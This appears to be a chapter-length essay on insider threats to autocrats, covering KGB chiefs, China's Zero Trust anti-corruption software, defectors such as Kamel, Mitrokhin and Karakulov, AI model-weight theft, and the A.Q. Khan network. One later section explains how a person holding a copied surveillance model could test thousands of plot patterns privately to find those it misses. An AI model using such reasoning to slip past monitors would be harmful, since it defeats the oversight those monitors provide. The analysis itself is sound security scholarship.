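Surveillance, like vetting, has to end with someone whom nobody else checks. In the Soviet Union that person was usually the head of the secret police. In October 1964 Vladimir Semichastny, who ran the KGB, helped Leonid Brezhnev to remove Nikita Khrushchev. Semichastny had replaced the guards at Khrushchev's homes by the time Khrushchev flew back to Moscow to face his accusers. A few weeks earlier, another official's former bodyguard had warned Khrushchev's son about the plot because he didn't trust the KGB. Khrushchev had the warning investigated but still went on holiday.

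In August 1991 the KGB's chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, organised the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, and the head of Gorbachev's own protection service went with the plotters to the villa where they isolated him. The KGB's special departments could hardly report the defence minister for joining the plot, because their own chairman was running it. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because some of the troops and KGB men involved would not attack the Russian parliament.

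Stalin removed his security chiefs, the last watchers, before they became dangerous. Thomson's *Watching the Watchers* describes how Stalin replaced Genrikh Yagoda with Nikolai Yezhov in 1936, and Yezhov with Lavrenty Beria in 1938. He had both dismissed men shot. Beria had been undermining Yezhov from inside the agency as his deputy, so Stalin was using an ambitious subordinate to watch the chief. That works only if the deputy understands the chief's job well enough to take it over, and a staff of twenty may have no such deputy.

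A ruler who blackmails a security official instead of executing him can keep him in his post. Hubert and Little note in a paper on *kompromat*, the Russian term for compromising material, that Stalin held such material on the men he appointed to run the secret police. But a secret police force is also well placed to collect it on the ruler. Erich Mielke, who ran East Germany's secret police, kept a red suitcase of papers about the early life of the country's leader, Erich Honecker. By several accounts, Mielke threatened to use what he knew when the Politburo met to remove Honecker in October 1989.

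A ruler can also act as the final overseer of the security services himself. According to Thomson, Xi Jinping ousted Zhou Yongkang, who had overseen China's internal security, and then put a new security commission under his own leadership. This would help little if the ruler depended on an engineer to interpret the access logs.

The twenty could also watch one another in a ring, an arrangement that would be unmanageable in an army. Each person would watch the next, and the twentieth would watch the first. A traitor would then need only his own watcher's silence. If each person had three watchers, he would need the silence of all three, but everyone would also have three colleagues to watch, which would leave less time for running the state.

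### China's Zero Trust system

Software seems to let a government monitor its personnel without relying on a watcher who has ambitions, and China has tried it on officials. Chen's (2019) South China Morning Post report, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, describes a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences built with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies. The system could draw on more than 150 protected government databases. It mapped officials' relationships and looked for signs such as a jump in someone's savings, or a car or a bid for a public contract in the name of a friend or relative. It then estimated how likely each event was to involve corruption and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a set level.

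From 2012 onwards, the system caught 8,721 officials for embezzlement, nepotism and similar offences. Most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. One official in Hunan province said the system was meant to "save" people at an early stage of corruption, and that its results were only a reference because humans checked them and made the decision.

That total does not show that Zero Trust caught more people than investigators would have caught without it. By one estimate, the party's ordinary discipline system punished more than 1.4 million people over the same years. Zero Trust covered 30 counties and cities, about 1 per cent of the country's administrative area, and 1 per cent of 1.4 million is 14,000. The 30 places were poor and remote and probably had fewer officials than average, so the software may have done well there.

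The system's operators had chosen these places to avoid provoking powerful officials, but it still met resistance. A party official in Jiangxi province said that nobody wanted to hand over data, though "a bit of pressure" usually worked. Others asked what law allowed a computer to read the files. By February 2019 at least three local governments in Hunan had switched the system off, and the researchers saw little hope of extending it nationwide.

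Chen asks in his headline whether the system was too efficient. That may be the reason, but nearly all of his account comes from people who worked on the system and had an interest in thinking so. One of them also admitted that it was bad at explaining how it reached its conclusions, and an official accused without an explanation has a fair complaint even if he is guilty.

China has since returned to the idea in a narrower form. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that in January 2025 investigators in Zhejiang province detained a manager of state assets after software flagged oddities in the tendering for several public projects. Yang (2026), in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*, describes plans to extend such methods. Officials probably find software that checks bids easier to accept than software that reads their relatives' bank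 accounts.

All these systems look for corruption, which leaves traces in bank records and land registers. An engineer who has decided to help a plotter may leave no traces until he acts.

### False alarms on a staff of twenty

A security service that used software to look for traitors on its staff would have to choose between a high threshold that misses real threats and a low one that flags harmless people, a tradeoff that *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes. On a staff of twenty, each harmless person flagged would also be hard to replace.

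Assume that each of the twenty has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning traitor in any year. The detection rates below are invented.

| Threshold | Traitors caught | Loyal staff flagged each year | False alarms over 20 years | Chance of missing a traitor over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 0% | 0% | 0 | 33% |
| High | 40% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 21% |
| Middle | 70% | 1% | 4 | 11% |
| Low | 90% | 5% | 20 | 4% |

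Most alarms are false at every setting, from about seven in ten at the high threshold to 98 in 100 at the low one. A frightened ruler may still prefer the low threshold, because it cuts his risk from 33 per cent to 4. But if he dismisses everyone it flags, he will wrongly dismiss as many people over the 20 years as he employs. Each leaves with a grievance and knowledge of how his systems work. If each had even a one-in-fifty chance of selling that knowledge, the chance that at least one did so would be 33 per cent, the same as his original risk. Someone who has left can do less harm than someone with a password, but the gain is still clearly smaller than the last column suggests.

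Suspicion may also make the people who stay more likely to betray the ruler. The low threshold misses one traitor in ten, and the middle one misses three in ten. If the yearly false alarm made staff three times as likely to betray him, the low threshold would be no safer than the middle one.

Unlike a government scanning a nation, the ruler has only about one alarm a year and can investigate it quietly. A false alarm might therefore put the engineer through a week of inquiry without ending his career. But the investigator must be able to tell whether the engineer logged in at 3 a.m. to repair a fault or to create one. The person who can judge that is probably a close colleague, who may be covering for him or may want his job.

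The ruler also would not know which row of the table applied to him. A staff of twenty should produce a traitor about once in 50 years, which is far too seldom to train or test the software. Its makers would have to use examples from elsewhere, and engineers who can shape what the ruler sees could also shape what he believes about its accuracy. He would notice its mistakes, however. He would probably raise the alarm threshold after losing his best engineer to a false alarm, then lower it again after a scare. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings "threshold whiplash". A patient plotter would wait until the threshold was high.

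False alarms can also be deliberate. In 2022, during a bank scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. Someone in the palace who controlled the alarm threshold could remove a rival in the same way, and the detection would look routine to the ruler.

### Deterrence and flight

Surveillance may work mostly through fear, since people who think the state sees everything behave as if it did. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard might be looking at any inmate at any moment. The bluff may work on the public for years, but it would hardly work on the remaining staff, some of whom built the system and know what it misses.

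Fear can also drive away people who had not planned to leave. In June 1938 Genrikh Lyushkov, who ran the secret police in the Soviet Far East, was summoned to Moscow. He had watched Stalin destroy Yagoda's men, guessed the purpose of the summons, and walked across the border to the Japanese. A month later Alexander Orlov, the senior Soviet intelligence officer in Spain, received a similar summons and fled to North America with his wife and daughter. He wrote to Yezhov offering to keep quiet about the agents he knew if Moscow left his relatives alone, and he seems to have done so. Neither man is known to have been disloyal before he was summoned.

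Most Soviet officers recalled during Stalin's purges seem to have gone home. Theodore Maly, who had handled some of the best Soviet agents in Britain, returned in 1937 suspecting he would be killed, and Stalin's police shot him. So a purge need not empty a service. But a staff of twenty could not withstand many refusals, and Hubert and Little point out that extreme punishments deprive a leader of the able people he punishes and may deter others like them from joining.

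Under Zero Trust, a superior quietly warned an official and usually let him keep his job. This softer practice might deter wrongdoing without giving people much reason to flee. It suits petty theft better than treason, because a ruler is unlikely to send a mild warning to someone he thinks is about to hand over his army.

The ruler's engineers would know that. One of them would also maintain the software, and if it flagged him, he might well see the alert first. He would then have to guess whether the ruler would believe him, with perhaps a few hours left to flee.

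## Defectors with concentrated knowledge

An engineer who fled the country before the ruler's investigators reached him would take what he knew to the ruler's enemies. The damage would depend on how much one person could know, and on how much of it the ruler could change after he left. A minister in Saddam Hussein's Iraq, an archivist in the KGB and a communications engineer in Vladimir Putin's protection service all defected with unusually concentrated knowledge, and each exposed his own service's secrets.

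### Hussein Kamel

Saddam had tied Hussein Kamel to himself about as closely as a ruler can. Kamel was his cousin and had married one of his daughters, and Kamel's brother had married another. Kamel had served in the presidential guard and commanded the Republican Guard before taking over Iraq's arms industry, including its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. By 1995, according to the historian Amatzia Baram, he was the second most powerful man in the regime.

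On the night of 7 August 1995, a line of cars drove from Iraq into Jordan. *Hussein Kamil*, a chapter in Woods, Palkki and Stout's (2012) study of Saddam's tape recordings, describes how Saddam woke to learn that his son-in-law had defected. About thirty people went with Kamel, including his brother and the brothers' wives, both daughters of Saddam. Baram says the convoy crossed the border in less than fifteen minutes and finds this unsurprising, given that Kamel was leading it. Iraq had many people watching its officers, but no border guard was going to delay the second most powerful man in the state.

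Kamel told UN inspectors that he left because the regime would never change and was planning to invade Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. That may be partly true, but he had helped run the regime for years. Time interviewed him that September, called him a hard-liner responsible for brutal repression of Shias and Kurds, and thought he was lying when he denied having met the CIA. Historians usually also mention his feud with Saddam's elder son, Uday, who shot one of Saddam's half-brothers at a party on the night Kamel fled. Uday was the heir, and he became Kamel's enemy because Kamel's marriage into the family had brought him close to the succession.

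The Iraqi government began giving up its secrets before the inspectors had met Kamel. It invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to Baghdad to collect information that it said Kamel had ordered officials to withhold, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1995). It also withdrew an ultimatum to Rolf Ekeus, head of UNSCOM, the UN commission charged with disarming Iraq. Officials then took Ekeus to a farm where they said Kamel had hidden documents, and handed over more than half a million pages. They also admitted that Iraq had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, which it had denied a month earlier.

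Ekeus met Kamel in Amman on 22 August, and one of his staff took notes, published as UNSCOM's *Note for the File*. On biological weapons, Kamel mostly confirmed what Ekeus had just heard in Baghdad. He said Iraq had made very few biological warheads for missiles, and agreed when Ekeus suggested 25. The government had admitted to a crash programme, begun in August 1990, to make a bomb from reactor fuel, but Kamel said this was untrue. Much of the damage therefore came from what Saddam's officials feared he would say, because they could not know what he had already told the Jordanians or the Americans.

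Kamel did add that the main centrifuge work had been at a site called Rashdiyah, which Iraq had concealed by pointing inspectors to another one. He said officials had told weapons staff to take documents home, and that the blueprints for missiles still existed. He also said two Russian missile launchers were hidden in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear programme. He could not say where, but told Ekeus that Saddam's younger son, Qusay, knew. He may have been withholding the location to bargain with, but if he was telling the truth, Saddam had kept part of the secret from the man who ran the weapons industry.

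Kamel's defection hurt Saddam considerably. Two days later, an official in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1995) cited it as evidence that refusing to discuss lifting sanctions was working. MEES's *Husain Kamil's Defection Dampens Hopes Of Lifting Of Sanctions* (1995) presented a similar view from the oil market. Hansard (1995) records a British minister saying that the inspectors' October reports to the Security Council drew on useful information from Kamel. In 1996 the inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam, Iraq's main anthrax factory.

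Kamel also told Ekeus that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. American searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion, so he seems to have been right. But the half a million pages of documents on a farm had made Iraq's later denials hard to believe, and American officials who wanted the invasion cited his defection as a reason to distrust those denials.

Kamel did not weaken Saddam's hold on Iraq, and Saddam ruled until 2003. Kamel called publicly for the regime's overthrow, but no unit he had commanded rose in support. In February 1996, after pleas from his family and assurances from Baghdad, he went home and was killed within days. Asia Times (2003) blames Saddam's secret services. Kamel's uncle, Ali Hassan al-Majid, claimed the killing for the clan: "We have cut off the treacherous branch from our noble family tree." The family ties that had failed to keep Kamel in Baghdad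 helped bring him back.

### Vasili Mitrokhin

After Vasili Mitrokhin botched assignments abroad, the KGB moved him to the archives of its foreign intelligence directorate in 1956 (Ericson 2025, *The Spy in the Archive*, a review of Gordon Corera's book of that name). In 1972 the directorate moved to new headquarters outside Moscow and put him in charge of transferring about 300,000 files. An officer who ran agents would normally have seen only his own cases, but Mitrokhin could read everyone's because, like Edward Snowden later, he looked after the records.

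Vasili Mitrokhin spent twelve years taking notes from KGB files. At first he hid scraps of paper in his shoes, and after a few months he put them in his jacket pockets, according to the University of Cambridge (2014). At weekends he buried them at his country house. He told nobody, not even his wife, so the KGB's informers had no conversation to report. The KGB's guards were also careless. Ericson repeats a story from Corera's book about a drunk who was found asleep on a window sill at the KGB's headquarters and had no idea how he had got in.

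The KGB had vetted Mitrokhin when he joined in 1948, but no background check could have predicted how reading its archive would affect him. Day after day he compared what the party said in public with what the files recorded, and he came to hate the organisation. The auditors of an automated state would read similar records, such as whom the machines had arrested and why, so the job that required the most trust might also be the one most likely to turn someone against the state.

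Mitrokhin retired in 1984 and typed up much of the material in ten volumes, but he did not try to hand it over until the Soviet Union had collapsed. He offered it to the Americans, who turned him away. On 24 March 1992 he walked into a British embassy in the Baltic states, and two weeks later he returned with more than 2,000 typed pages, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *The Mitrokhin Inquiry Report* (2000). British intelligence brought him and his family out of Russia that autumn. He told the British that he wanted to do as much damage as possible to the old KGB and the party elite.

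One envelope of his notes contained details of 645 KGB agents and contacts. British agencies turned the material into more than 3,500 reports for 36 countries, which identified about 1,000 agents (Judd, 2025, *Everyone who was anyone in Russia was spied on*). American investigators used it against Robert Lipka, a former National Security Agency employee who had sold secrets to Moscow in the 1960s. British intelligence thought the notes would also neutralise many of the agents Russia had inherited from the KGB.

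If an ordinary KGB officer abroad could have named ten agents, Mitrokhin, who named a thousand, would have done a hundred times as much damage. That is still less than the 500-fold difference at which a staff of twenty becomes more dangerous than 10,000 officials.

Even that count overstates his value, because his notes stopped in 1984 and many of the people in them were dead or already convicted. Britain received more than 200 leads. The Security Service, Britain's counter-espionage agency, put most of the new ones in its two lowest categories of importance. It had already concluded in 1966 that the best-known suspect, Melita Norwood, had been a Soviet spy. It estimated that her information from a metals research association had saved Soviet atomic scientists a few weeks at most.

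The sources on Mitrokhin also have an interest in the story, because the British agencies that assessed his material had recruited him. Hansard (2000) records that the British government read the archive as proof that its own agencies had contained the KGB. Mitrokhin brought out no original documents, and Churchill Archives Centre's *The Papers of Vasiliy Mitrokhin (1922–2004)* states that the college holding his papers cannot verify them. The convictions and the agreement with other evidence are good reasons to believe most of what he wrote, but a Security Service lawyer advised that British courts would probably not accept his notes as evidence.

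### Gleb Karakulov

Of the three, Gleb Karakulov had the job most like one in an automated state. He was a captain and an engineer in the Federal Protection Service, which guards Russia's leaders, and worked in the unit that provides Putin and the prime minister with encrypted communications around the clock. Over 13 years he accompanied Putin on more than 180 trips, according to The Moscow Times (2023), but The Bell's *Security officer who fled Russia tells of Putin's growing isolation* reports that he never spoke to Putin.

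In October 2022 he went with Putin to a summit in Astana, Kazakhstan. His wife and daughter secretly joined him there, and on the last day the three of them flew to Istanbul, according to The Insider's *Putin doesn’t care about the lives of your loved ones*. Keeping an official's family at home is an old way of making sure he returns. But Russians can enter Kazakhstan without a visa, and more than 200,000 had gone there in the previous weeks to escape mobilisation, so his wife and daughter were unlikely to stand out.

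He said he could not go on serving a president he considered a war criminal. In his thirteen years of service, his superiors had no way to test how he would react to an invasion that nobody had yet ordered. He left only a couple of years before retirement, so a ruler who relied on pay to keep people loyal would have judged him safe.

Karakulov gave an interview to the Dossier Center, an investigative group founded by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of Putin. He said that Putin uses neither the internet nor a mobile phone and depends on Russian television and reports from the people around him. Staff had to quarantine for two weeks before sharing a room with him, even for 15 minutes. Putin also travelled in a train that looked like an ordinary one, because it was harder to track than a plane.

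The group had a political interest in these claims, but reporters checked some of them. According to Meduza (2023), records of a desertion case against Karakulov helped confirm his identity. The Guardian reviewed the interview before publishing its own report, which The Irish Times (2023) carried. The Russian outlet Proekt had already written about the train.

The public account probably leaves out the most valuable part of what he knew, which would be how the equipment worked. The Washington Times (2023) could not find out which country had taken him in, and an American official with access to intelligence declined to discuss him. If he did describe the equipment to a foreign service, the Kremlin could replace it and change the codes, routes and crews. That would be inconvenient and perhaps expensive, but Putin remained in office after the defection.

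### Losing secrets and losing power

Karakulov could have hurt Putin much more by staying, because someone who leaves can reveal how the ruler's system works but can no longer operate it. When plotters isolated Mikhail Gorbachev at his villa in August 1991, they first cut his telephones, which required the help of people in jobs like Karakulov's.

| Insider | What he could do in his post | What he could do after leaving |
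|---|---|---|
| Kamel | Give orders to arms factories and use his contacts in the guard units | Describe hidden weapons programmes |
| Mitrokhin | Remove or falsify records of agents | Identify agents |
| Karakulov | Cut or bug the president's communications | Describe the president's habits and equipment |
| Engineer in an automated state | Change instructions, hide alerts or shut systems down | Give a rival a copy of the model |

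Kamel told Ekeus that he had considered resigning and had decided not to work against the regime from inside Iraq. Mitrokhin did not approach any government until he had been retired for eight years.

Looking only at defectors therefore understates the danger to a ruler. People who fight him from inside the palace are recorded as coup plotters, and A.Q. Khan, who sold Pakistan's nuclear technology while still running part of its programme, does not count as a defector either. The three men's careers are decent evidence that regimes can survive the loss of secrets, even very large losses, but not that they can survive an insider who uses his access against them.

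By inference, a ruler might be safer letting a disaffected engineer leave. He could cancel the engineer's passwords the same day, and an engineer who feels trapped has more reason to join a plot. Genrikh Lyushkov and Alexander Orlov fled because they feared Stalin, and a milder ruler might have kept both. The argument is much weaker if the engineer could take the whole system with him.

### When one person can copy the system

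The best-documented recent theft from an AI company was of designs rather than models. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, spent about a year from May 2022 uploading confidential files to a personal account. The files covered Google's specialised AI chips, the networking between them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

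Ding's motive looks like ordinary ambition. A few months after he began copying, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document as saying of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While he was in China promoting the company, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would seem to be at the office, a deception that badge tracking alone can't detect.

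In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison and each trade secrets count up to 10, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft systematic and brazen, but on 1 September sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*.

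Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). A dictator could punish an engineer far more severely and without proving intent. But Ding had seen the possible sentences for this kind of theft, as any engineer in Silicon Valley can, and he probably did not expect to be caught.

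Whoever received Ding's files would still have had to get chips made, build data centres and train a model, which takes years and a great deal of money. Someone with a finished model's weights needs only enough computers to run it. Weights have already leaked on a small scale. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral put a version of one of its models online, as Mistral's chief executive confirmed. Mistral carried on much as before, but the model was old and the company did not rely on it for security. A similar leak could do more harm to a state that relied on the model to detect plots.

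Copying is also much faster now. At an hour per file, Mitrokhin would have needed 150 years of full-time work to read his whole archive, so he had to choose. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. An engineer could copy it in 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A ruler can slow the engineer down by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to do this. With a limit of one megabit a second, the same copy would take about six months, and the engineer would have to go unnoticed throughout.

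Buyers could also use a stolen model without a defector to explain it. British intelligence took six years to translate Mitrokhin's material and needed his help to read his handwriting, and Kamel's interrogators depended on his memory and honesty. Buyers could run a copied model the same evening, and it would work exactly as it did for the ruler.

If a defector leaks a copy of a ruler's surveillance model, losing the secret is close to losing power, because plotters can test their plans on the copy. If the model looked for plots in patterns of calls and meetings and missed one pattern in 1,000, a plotter who tried one on the real system would have a 99.9 per cent chance of setting off the alarm. With a copy, he could test 10,000 patterns in private, find about ten that the model missed, and organise the plot around one of them.

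The ruler could make his drones obey only signed orders, so that a copy of the model would not let anyone command them. He could store the alarm threshold separately from the weights, so that a thief would have to guess it, and use a second model from a different developer to check the first. He could also retrain the model, although the new version might miss many of the same patterns. After Karakulov fled, the Kremlin knew it had codes to change. But if an engineer copied the model and came to work the next morning, the ruler might see no reason to change anything, because the original would still be working normally on his machines.

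## The A.Q. Khan network

An engineer who copies secret technology can sell it for years while keeping his job. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, much of it while he ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's own bomb. In 2004 he confessed on television and said he had acted without permission. Many who have studied the case think senior officers knew about at least some of the sales.

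### From Amsterdam to Kahuta

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, which gradually raises the share of the lighter atoms a bomb needs. In 1972 Khan joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that did research for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company developing these machines. The firm had him translate German papers on a new design. A colleague, Frits Veerman, saw centrifuge drawings in Khan's home and reported him, but Veerman's superiors did little. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone so that the agency could follow him.

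After India's nuclear test in 1974, Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. He left the Netherlands at the end of 1975 with "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints for the plant", according to a 1979 Washington Post article quoted in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007). The lists may have mattered as much as the blueprints, because Pakistan could not yet make the parts. The first centrifuge he developed in Pakistan, the P-1, used a Urenco design (*Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, Arms Control Today).

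In 1976 Bhutto's government gave A.Q. Khan his own enrichment project at Kahuta, near Islamabad, separate from the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. General Zia ul-Haq, who overthrew Bhutto the next year, later renamed the project Khan Research Laboratories.

### What the customers received

The table relies on International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors for Iran and Libya, and on Khan's written confession for North Korea. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, summarised the confession in *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007).

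| Customer | Dates | Main goods |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 | P-1 drawings and parts of two centrifuges |
| Iran | 1994–1996 | P-1 parts, then drawings of the more advanced P-2 |
| North Korea | Late 1990s to about 2002 | About two dozen centrifuges, drawings and uranium gas |
| Libya | 1991–2003 | 20 complete P-1s, parts for 200 more, two P-2s, many P-2 parts, about 2 tonnes of uranium gas and a bomb design |

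Khan made his first known offer in January 1984, before any of these sales. He offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official, who thought it too demanding for his country. Libya left the meeting out of the history it gave inspectors in 2003, and they learned of it only when members of the network talked in 2007, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008).

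The network behaved much like a trading company selling off unsold stock. Libya agreed to buy P-1 technology in 1991, but UN sanctions interrupted the deal the next year and much of the equipment stayed in Dubai. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007) concludes that Libya had originally ordered most of what Iran received from 1994. When Iran complained about the quality, the network gave it the P-2 drawings as compensation. The network also gave Iran instructions for casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in bomb cores. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) reports that Iran told inspectors it had never asked for these instructions.

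In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Iraqi intelligence recorded an offer from Khan to help build a bomb. The Iraqis suspected a trap and did not accept.

Libya's last order was the largest, first for 5,000 P-2 centrifuges and then for 10,000. The network found suppliers in about a dozen countries, and parts began arriving in large numbers in December 2002, but without the rotors, the parts that spin.

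### The *BBC China* and the confession

In October 2003 Italian authorities searched the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya, after a tip from American and British intelligence. They missed another container of P-2 parts on the same ship, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya*. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had overseen production of the parts in Malaysia, later said that he had been helping the CIA.

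On 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programme. Its officials handed over the bomb design in bags from an Islamabad tailor.

On 4 February 2004 Khan appeared on national television, took full responsibility and said that no official had authorised him. The next day President Pervez Musharraf, who had taken power in a 1999 coup, pardoned him but kept him under house arrest. Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him and never published his written confession. In 2008 Khan retracted the confession and said he had been made a scapegoat. A court ended his detention in 2009, and the government gave him a state funeral when he died in 2021.

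### Why nobody in Pakistan stopped him

Khan's official job required him to smuggle, because Western governments restricted exports to Pakistan. His laboratory bought through front companies and false customers. IISS found that he began ordering many more components than Pakistan needed, and nobody questioned him. Pakistan's move to the P-2 centrifuge in the 1980s also left him with surplus P-1s. An auditor who found an invoice from a Dubai company would have had trouble telling whether the goods were for Kahuta or Tehran.

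Officials investigated A.Q. Khan, without much result. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, lists several attempts in a chapter of Sokolski's *Pakistan's Nuclear Future* (2008). An army inquiry into the laboratory's purchases produced no result. In 1989 the main military intelligence service, the ISI, reported suspicious activity to President Ghulam Ishaq Khan, an old patron of the scientist, but the president only told the scientist to be careful. After Musharraf's coup, a new anti-corruption bureau found unapproved transactions but dropped the matter as too sensitive.

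The laboratory's security officers reported to Khan. Their task was to keep foreign spies out, and they had no orders to watch what their director sent abroad. The government also compartmentalised knowledge of the programme, and IISS thinks this secrecy helped him act independently.

Pakistan had two rival nuclear organisations. According to IISS, the rivalry between Khan's laboratory and its competitors made them more secretive and encouraged shady business practices, though a ruler might hope that rivals would expose each other's misconduct.

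After Zia died in 1988, the president, the prime minister and the army chief shared power, and Khan needed only one of them to protect him. If each independently had a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to a sale, the chance that at least one agreed was 49 per cent. If Khan had needed all three to agree, the chance would have been under 1 per cent.

He was also famous. Pakistanis called him the father of the bomb, which IISS considers an exaggeration, since his job was to enrich uranium. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan aided Iran* reported that observers thought handing him over to Washington would inflame the public. His fame therefore protected him from punishment even after he confessed. Most of his accomplices abroad also escaped serious punishment. Mark Fitzpatrick (2007), who edited the IISS dossier, told Congress that only a handful of about 40 publicly identified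 associates were in prison.

### How much the state knew

Nearly everyone with first-hand knowledge of the network has had a reason to mislead. Khan confessed while in custody, then blamed the generals once he felt safer. The generals and former prime ministers had their own reputations to protect. Physical evidence, shipping routes and foreign records are more reliable, and they suggest that who was responsible varied by customer.

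The Libyan sales are the best evidence that Khan could act without the state. The network made the parts in Malaysia, Turkey, Europe and South Africa and shipped them through Dubai, so IISS treats these sales as almost entirely private. Pakistan had no obvious strategic reason to arm Libya. The January 1984 offer came three years before General Mirza Aslam Beg, the officer who features most in accounts of the Iranian deals, became deputy chief of the army. But Zia ruled Pakistan in 1984, and no public evidence settles whether he knew of the offer. Libya had helped to pay for Pakistan's programme in the 1970s, and Tertrais suggests Khan may have seen the later sales as repaying a debt.

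The Iranian case is harder to judge. Pakistan and Iran signed a secret nuclear cooperation agreement in 1987, and Zia seems to have approved limited cooperation. Beg became army chief in 1988 and wanted an alliance with Iran against American pressure. Benazir Bhutto, Zulfikar's daughter and then prime minister, said Iran's leader Hashemi Rafsanjani told her in 1989 that Pakistan's military had offered nuclear technology. She said she refused to approve the offer. Khan said Beg authorised the transfers, and Beg denied it.

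A document shows that the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wrote to the prime minister on 28 February 1987, and that the prime minister endorsed the purchase five days later. Nobody has published a Pakistani equivalent. IISS concludes that Khan probably had some signal from his superiors, but it found no evidence of a clear order. The second round of sales to Iran, largely of goods that Libya had ordered, looks more like a commercial deal than a military strategy. Even so, Tertrais is certain that several leaders knew about it.

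The case for official involvement is strongest for North Korea, because Pakistan got missiles from it. Benazir Bhutto visited Pyongyang in December 1993 and agreed to buy missiles, which Khan's laboratory turned into Pakistan's Ghauri. The centrifuges probably travelled on chartered air force flights. North Korean experts visited Kahuta, and Tertrais writes that Khan reportedly told interrogators that two successive army chiefs, Abdul Wahid Kakar and Jehangir Karamat, had known and approved. In 2011 Khan released a letter, supposedly from a North Korean official, that described a $3 million payment to Karamat. Karamat called it a forgery, and outside experts disagreed about whether it was genuine.

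Pakistani governments have replied that they paid cash for the missiles, in which case they had no need to trade centrifuges for them. The flights are weaker evidence than they seem, because the air force would have carried missile parts on the same route, and an officer could have approved a flight without knowing what was in every crate. Still, Pakistan was short of foreign currency by 1996, which would have made trading technology for missiles attractive. American officials raised the nuclear transfers with the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, in the late 1990s. He promised not to transfer nuclear weapons but would not promise anything more.

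Insiders' accounts mostly blame A.Q. Khan. The fullest is *Eating Grass* (2012) by Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who had worked on Pakistan's nuclear policy. He mainly blames A.Q. Khan's autonomy and weak oversight, and does not accept that the state had a policy of selling nuclear technology. He knew the system well, but he had also served in the organisation that Pakistan created to repair it. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran that organisation, said that senior commanders did not know about the North Korean dealings until 2000. That does not explain why some transfers to North Korea seem to have continued until 2002.

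IISS concludes that Khan was both an official and a private businessman, and that the mix varied from deal to deal. It also separates knowing about a sale from authorising it, which seems right. On the public evidence, some senior officers probably knew about the North Korean centrifuges, and several leaders knew of nuclear talks with Iran. Nobody has shown that any of these officers or leaders knew the details of the Libyan order before 2000.

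### The Strategic Plans Division

Musharraf's government set up a National Command Authority in February 2000 to control the nuclear programme, with the Strategic Plans Division as its permanent staff. An army general heads the division, which took over supervision of the laboratories' budgets and security, so the guards at Kahuta no longer answered only to Khan. It also screens staff for reliability, as the American programme does, and rechecks them periodically. In 2004 Pakistan passed a stricter export control law.

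The exposure of Khan's sales probably helped these reforms. Peter Lavoy's chapter *Islamabad's Nuclear Posture*, in Sokolski's book, counts it among three crises that complicated Pakistan's efforts to build a command system but ultimately made them easier. In a 2007 dossier, IISS judged that the new controls were robust and appeared to be working, and that Khan's laboratory now only enriched uranium. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that a Foreign Office spokeswoman cited that finding but dismissed the rest of the dossier as "nothing new".

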